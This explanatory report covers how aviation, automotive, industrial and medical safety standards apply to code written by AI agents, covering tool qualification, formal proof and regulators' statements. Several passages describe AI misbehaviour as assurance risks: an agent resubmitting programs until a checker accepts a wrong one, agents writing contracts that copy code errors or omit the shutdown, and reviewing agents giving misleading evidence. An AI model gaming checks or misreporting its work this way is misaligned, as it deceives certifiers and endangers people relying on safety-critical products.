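Under DO-178C, a manufacturer needs to qualify a tool only if the tool eliminates, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody will verify its output in the way the standard requires. The tool qualification level (TQL) then depends on what the tool could do wrong and on the level of the aircraft software, with TQL-1 being the most demanding.

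| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when its result also justifies skipping other required work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, with no other work skipped | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A language model that drafts the heater monitor could put an error into it. If nobody checked the code, the model would need to be qualified to TQL-1 for Level A software. That level requires written requirements for the tool itself, code that traces to them, and tests about as thorough as those for the aircraft's software. The code generator for SCADE, the diagram language, comes with this kind of evidence. Nobody can trace a language model's billions of numerical weights to requirements, because they come from training.

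The manufacturer can avoid qualifying the model by verifying everything the model writes. Manufacturers already leave most compilers unqualified, because their tests run on the compiled program and would reveal most of the compiler's mistakes.

Full manual verification takes as much work as before, so a manufacturer might hand some of it to a prover. The prover can miss errors but not introduce them, which puts it at TQL-5. The evidence for TQL-5 is mostly a description of what the tool must do in this project and tests showing that it does it. If the manufacturer also relies on the proof to skip tests of overflow protection, the prover needs TQL-4 for Level A software. Either level is much easier to reach than TQL-1, so it makes sense to qualify the prover instead of the model. AdaCore's GNAT Foundry divides the work the same way.

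Verification tools get lower qualification levels because they cause harm only when someone makes an error and the tool misses it. That reasoning is weaker when an agent keeps submitting programs until the tool accepts one. On a hard task, where correct programs are rare, even a checker that seldom accepts a wrong program can pass more wrong programs than correct ones. A manufacturer using such a search has good reason to demand more evidence about the checker than TQL-5 requires.

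### Tool confidence in cars and industry

ISO 26262 reaches a similar result using a different method. Engineers first decide whether a fault in the tool could introduce an error into the product or fail to detect one. If not, the tool needs no qualification. Otherwise, they judge how likely the rest of the process is to prevent or catch the error. A high chance gives tool confidence level 1 (TCL1), which requires no qualification, while a medium chance gives TCL2 and anything lower gives TCL3.

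A coding agent can introduce errors. If the manufacturer ships whatever passes the agent's own tests, the agent belongs in TCL3. There is a good case for TCL1 if people write the contract, a prover checks the code against it, and engineers test the result on the real heater. The case fails if the agent writes the contract, because it may copy the code's mistakes into the contract.

The prover can miss errors, so it needs the same analysis. If later tests would probably catch the errors it misses, the prover may need little or no qualification. If the manufacturer relies on the proof alone, the prover belongs in TCL3. ISO 26262 offers four ways to qualify a tool: experience from earlier use, an assessment of how its makers developed it, validation tests, or development according to a safety standard. For ASIL D at TCL3, it highly recommends the last two.

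*Tool Qualification for AI*, an online course chapter, notes that AI tools can give different outputs for the same input and that their makers keep updating them. A manufacturer could solve both problems by keeping a fixed copy of an open model and removing the randomness. Validation would still provide little evidence that the tool is reliable. By the formula used earlier for test hours, 1,000 independent tasks without an error would not rule out an error rate of 0.46%, and the rate could be higher on tasks unlike those in the test.

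IEC 61508 sorts software tools into three classes. T1 tools can't affect the program, even indirectly. T2 tools can fail to reveal a fault but can't introduce one, and T3 tools produce output that contributes to the program. The standard gives a text editor as its example of T1, but a coding agent built into that editor would be in T3, along with compilers. For a T3 tool, the manufacturer needs either evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or effective measures against failures that the tool's faults could cause.

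### What proof can replace in aircraft software

The FAA does not require proof that software is correct, and most manufacturers rely on reviews and tests. A developer's blog post, *DO-178C Traceability*, is wrong to claim that the FAA accepts only "provably correct" software. DO-333 lets manufacturers replace many reviews and tests with formal analysis, provided that the notation has a precise mathematical meaning, the method is sound, and engineers describe and justify every assumption.

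For the heater, a proof that `update_count` meets its contract could replace the function's unit tests and its review against the low-level requirements. Airbus replaced some unit tests with proofs on the A380 before DO-333 existed. If the proof is about C source, the manufacturer must also show that the property still holds after compilation, or verify the compiled code.

When proof replaces tests, there is no test coverage to measure. The manufacturer must instead show that the proof fully covers each requirement and that the set of requirements is complete. It must also show that the program has no unintended data flows or code that can never run. Completeness is the hardest of these to show when an agent writes the contracts, because they may leave out the shutdown altogether.

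Proof can't replace every test, because DO-333 still requires tests on the target computer to show that the compiled program works with the actual hardware. Someone has to run the heater's firmware on its own board, with its real interrupts, sensor and relay.

### What regulators and standards bodies have said

The clearest statement about AI tools comes from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) wrote that tools may not need qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". If a safety-related activity relies on an output without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. This is close to the existing rule in DO-178C. The paper covers AI tools in general and does not mention code, but a coding agent fits the description. A presentation by Waller, in *EASA Artificial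 Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, lists trustworthy AI tools as a separate part of EASA's work for 2024 to 2027.

In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA holds companies responsible for their products and for demonstrating compliance "regardless of how those artifacts are created". It gives high priority to research on using language models to develop software, test it and trace requirements. The FAA thinks such tools might do this work more reliably than people, but warns that they can invent material or fail to follow the criteria. In *BWB and AI* (2026), the aviation consultancy JDA Solutions finds no FAA rule or advisory circular on designing aircraft with AI, and expects the FAA to hold the resulting designs to existing requirements.

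Other recent aviation documents concern AI inside the product. The concept paper that EASA released for comment in June 2026 covers reinforcement learning and advanced automation. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are jointly writing ARP6983/ED-324, which EUROCAE describes as a process standard for aeronautical products that implement AI. EUROCAE had targeted June 30, 2026 for a draft. ELISA's slides from that month, *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), give the end of the year as the planned publication date.

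According to the same slides, ISO 22440, a draft standard on functional safety and AI, has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The standard may become the first international one to deal with coding agents directly. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, concerns AI in road vehicles.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has also said more about AI in devices than about AI that writes their code. In August 2026, it asked for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI. According to the law firm Katten, the paper is neither draft guidance nor policy. It covers devices in which generative AI is integral to the output or function, so it would not cover a pump that runs ordinary code written by a coding agent.

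FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) covers software that manufacturers use to make devices and manage quality. Hogan Lovells' *FDA finalizes computer software assurance guidance for production and quality system software* notes that manufacturers can apply an earlier version of the guidance to AI tools used for those purposes. That could include an AI tool that inspects finished pumps, but the guidance doesn't cover approval of the pumps' firmware.

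MISRA relaxes some of its C rules for code from generators such as Simulink's. eeNews Europe's *MISRA C launches 2025 guidelines for safer C* gives one example, the rules against names that confuse the letter l with the digit 1, which don't matter if no human reads the code. An agent's code may also go unread, but according to Parasoft, which sells checking tools, MISRA holds it to the same standard as human-written code. Parasoft adds that static analysis, peer review and unit testing are mandatory because language models lack the deterministic guarantees of generators that translate diagrams.

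MISRA's January 2025 document on code generation covers only such generators. It also shows why an agent's code is harder to check. For code generated from a model such as a Simulink diagram, ISO 26262 requires back-to-back testing, in which engineers run the model and the code on the same inputs and compare the results. Engineers can't run an English prompt, so they have nothing to compare an agent's code with unless they also build an executable model.

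### No public test case yet

As of early December 2026, no regulator or manufacturer appears to have publicly identified a safety-critical product that contains code written by an AI agent and has been certified or refused certification. Such products may exist, but the public summary of an FDA clearance need not state who or what wrote the code.

Published figures on "AI devices" count products that contain AI, so they don't show what safety standards require of AI-written code. Innolitics' *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* (2026) counts 963 AI-enabled devices among 2,589 pieces of medical software that the FDA has cleared since 2016. It names no cleared device whose code an AI wrote, and its worked example, a program that detects early heart failure, is hypothetical.

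### Does it matter who wrote the code?

Innolitics, a consultancy, argues that the existing process is enough. In its view, compliance with a standard depends on the evidence about the code, whoever wrote it. It points out that the FDA has cleared products whose software was developed in short cycles, which IEC 62304 had never forbidden, although many people in the industry had expected the FDA to reject them. Innolitics has a commercial interest in this view because it sells help with FDA clearance and guarantees clearance for some AI software. However, the FAA's position on responsibility is consistent with this view.

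For the heart-failure program, Innolitics would write requirements, analyse the hazards and put the AI-written algorithm inside a wrapper that checks its inputs and outputs. The wrapper could reject an impossible result, but a healthy reading for a sick patient would pass because it lies within the expected range. Innolitics also treats generated code as finished only after someone has reviewed and approved the change.

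The other side sees that review as the problem. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of software developers, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-written code, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Only 21% had another developer review the code. The survey was not specific to safety-critical work, where reviews are stricter and therefore slower. If a reviewer can carefully inspect 150 lines an hour, the 3,000 lines an agent might write in an afternoon would take 20 hours.

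The evidence DO-178C requires is also indirect. Meeting all 71 objectives does not give a failure rate, so trust in the process rests largely on its record with code that people wrote and understood, and people rarely produce hundreds of versions until one passes the tests. In its roadmap, the FAA notes that conventional assurance assumes a designer can explain every aspect of the design. The FAA was writing about neural networks, but the assumption also fails for ordinary code that nobody on the team understands.

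Wei and Zhu go further and argue that AI-written code accepted with minimal review has "no path to certification" under DO-178C, ISO 26262 or IEC 61508. Their pipeline, FORGE, uses formal verification to produce some of the missing evidence and works with modelling tools that industry already uses. They call the result a step toward certification, but so far they have tried it on Java, which is rare in firmware. ELISA's slides conclude that AI tools need a human in the loop until the qualification standard is updated.

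People still need to review AI-written code even when other agents check it. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a project whose tests and reviewing agents could give incomplete or misleading evidence, so people had to judge what each check had actually shown. *Generation and Verification* (2026), on a pilot at the car-parts supplier AUMOVIO, warns that a generator and its checker can miss the same errors. The pilot kept the two independent and had qualified engineers review the results.

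The objection about review is strongest where a manufacturer relies on tests and on people reading code. It is weaker where a sound prover checks the code, because people then need to read only the contracts and assumptions. These can also be long, as in the steering-fluid module at Scania.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) proposes that people approve the contract before the agent starts, examine counterexamples during development and read a report on the remaining risks before release. The agent's own tests would not count as evidence for release. In the paper's experiments, independent checks also blocked some correct programs, almost always because a test was invalid. A person could settle these cases quickly if they could see which tests the agent disputed and why.
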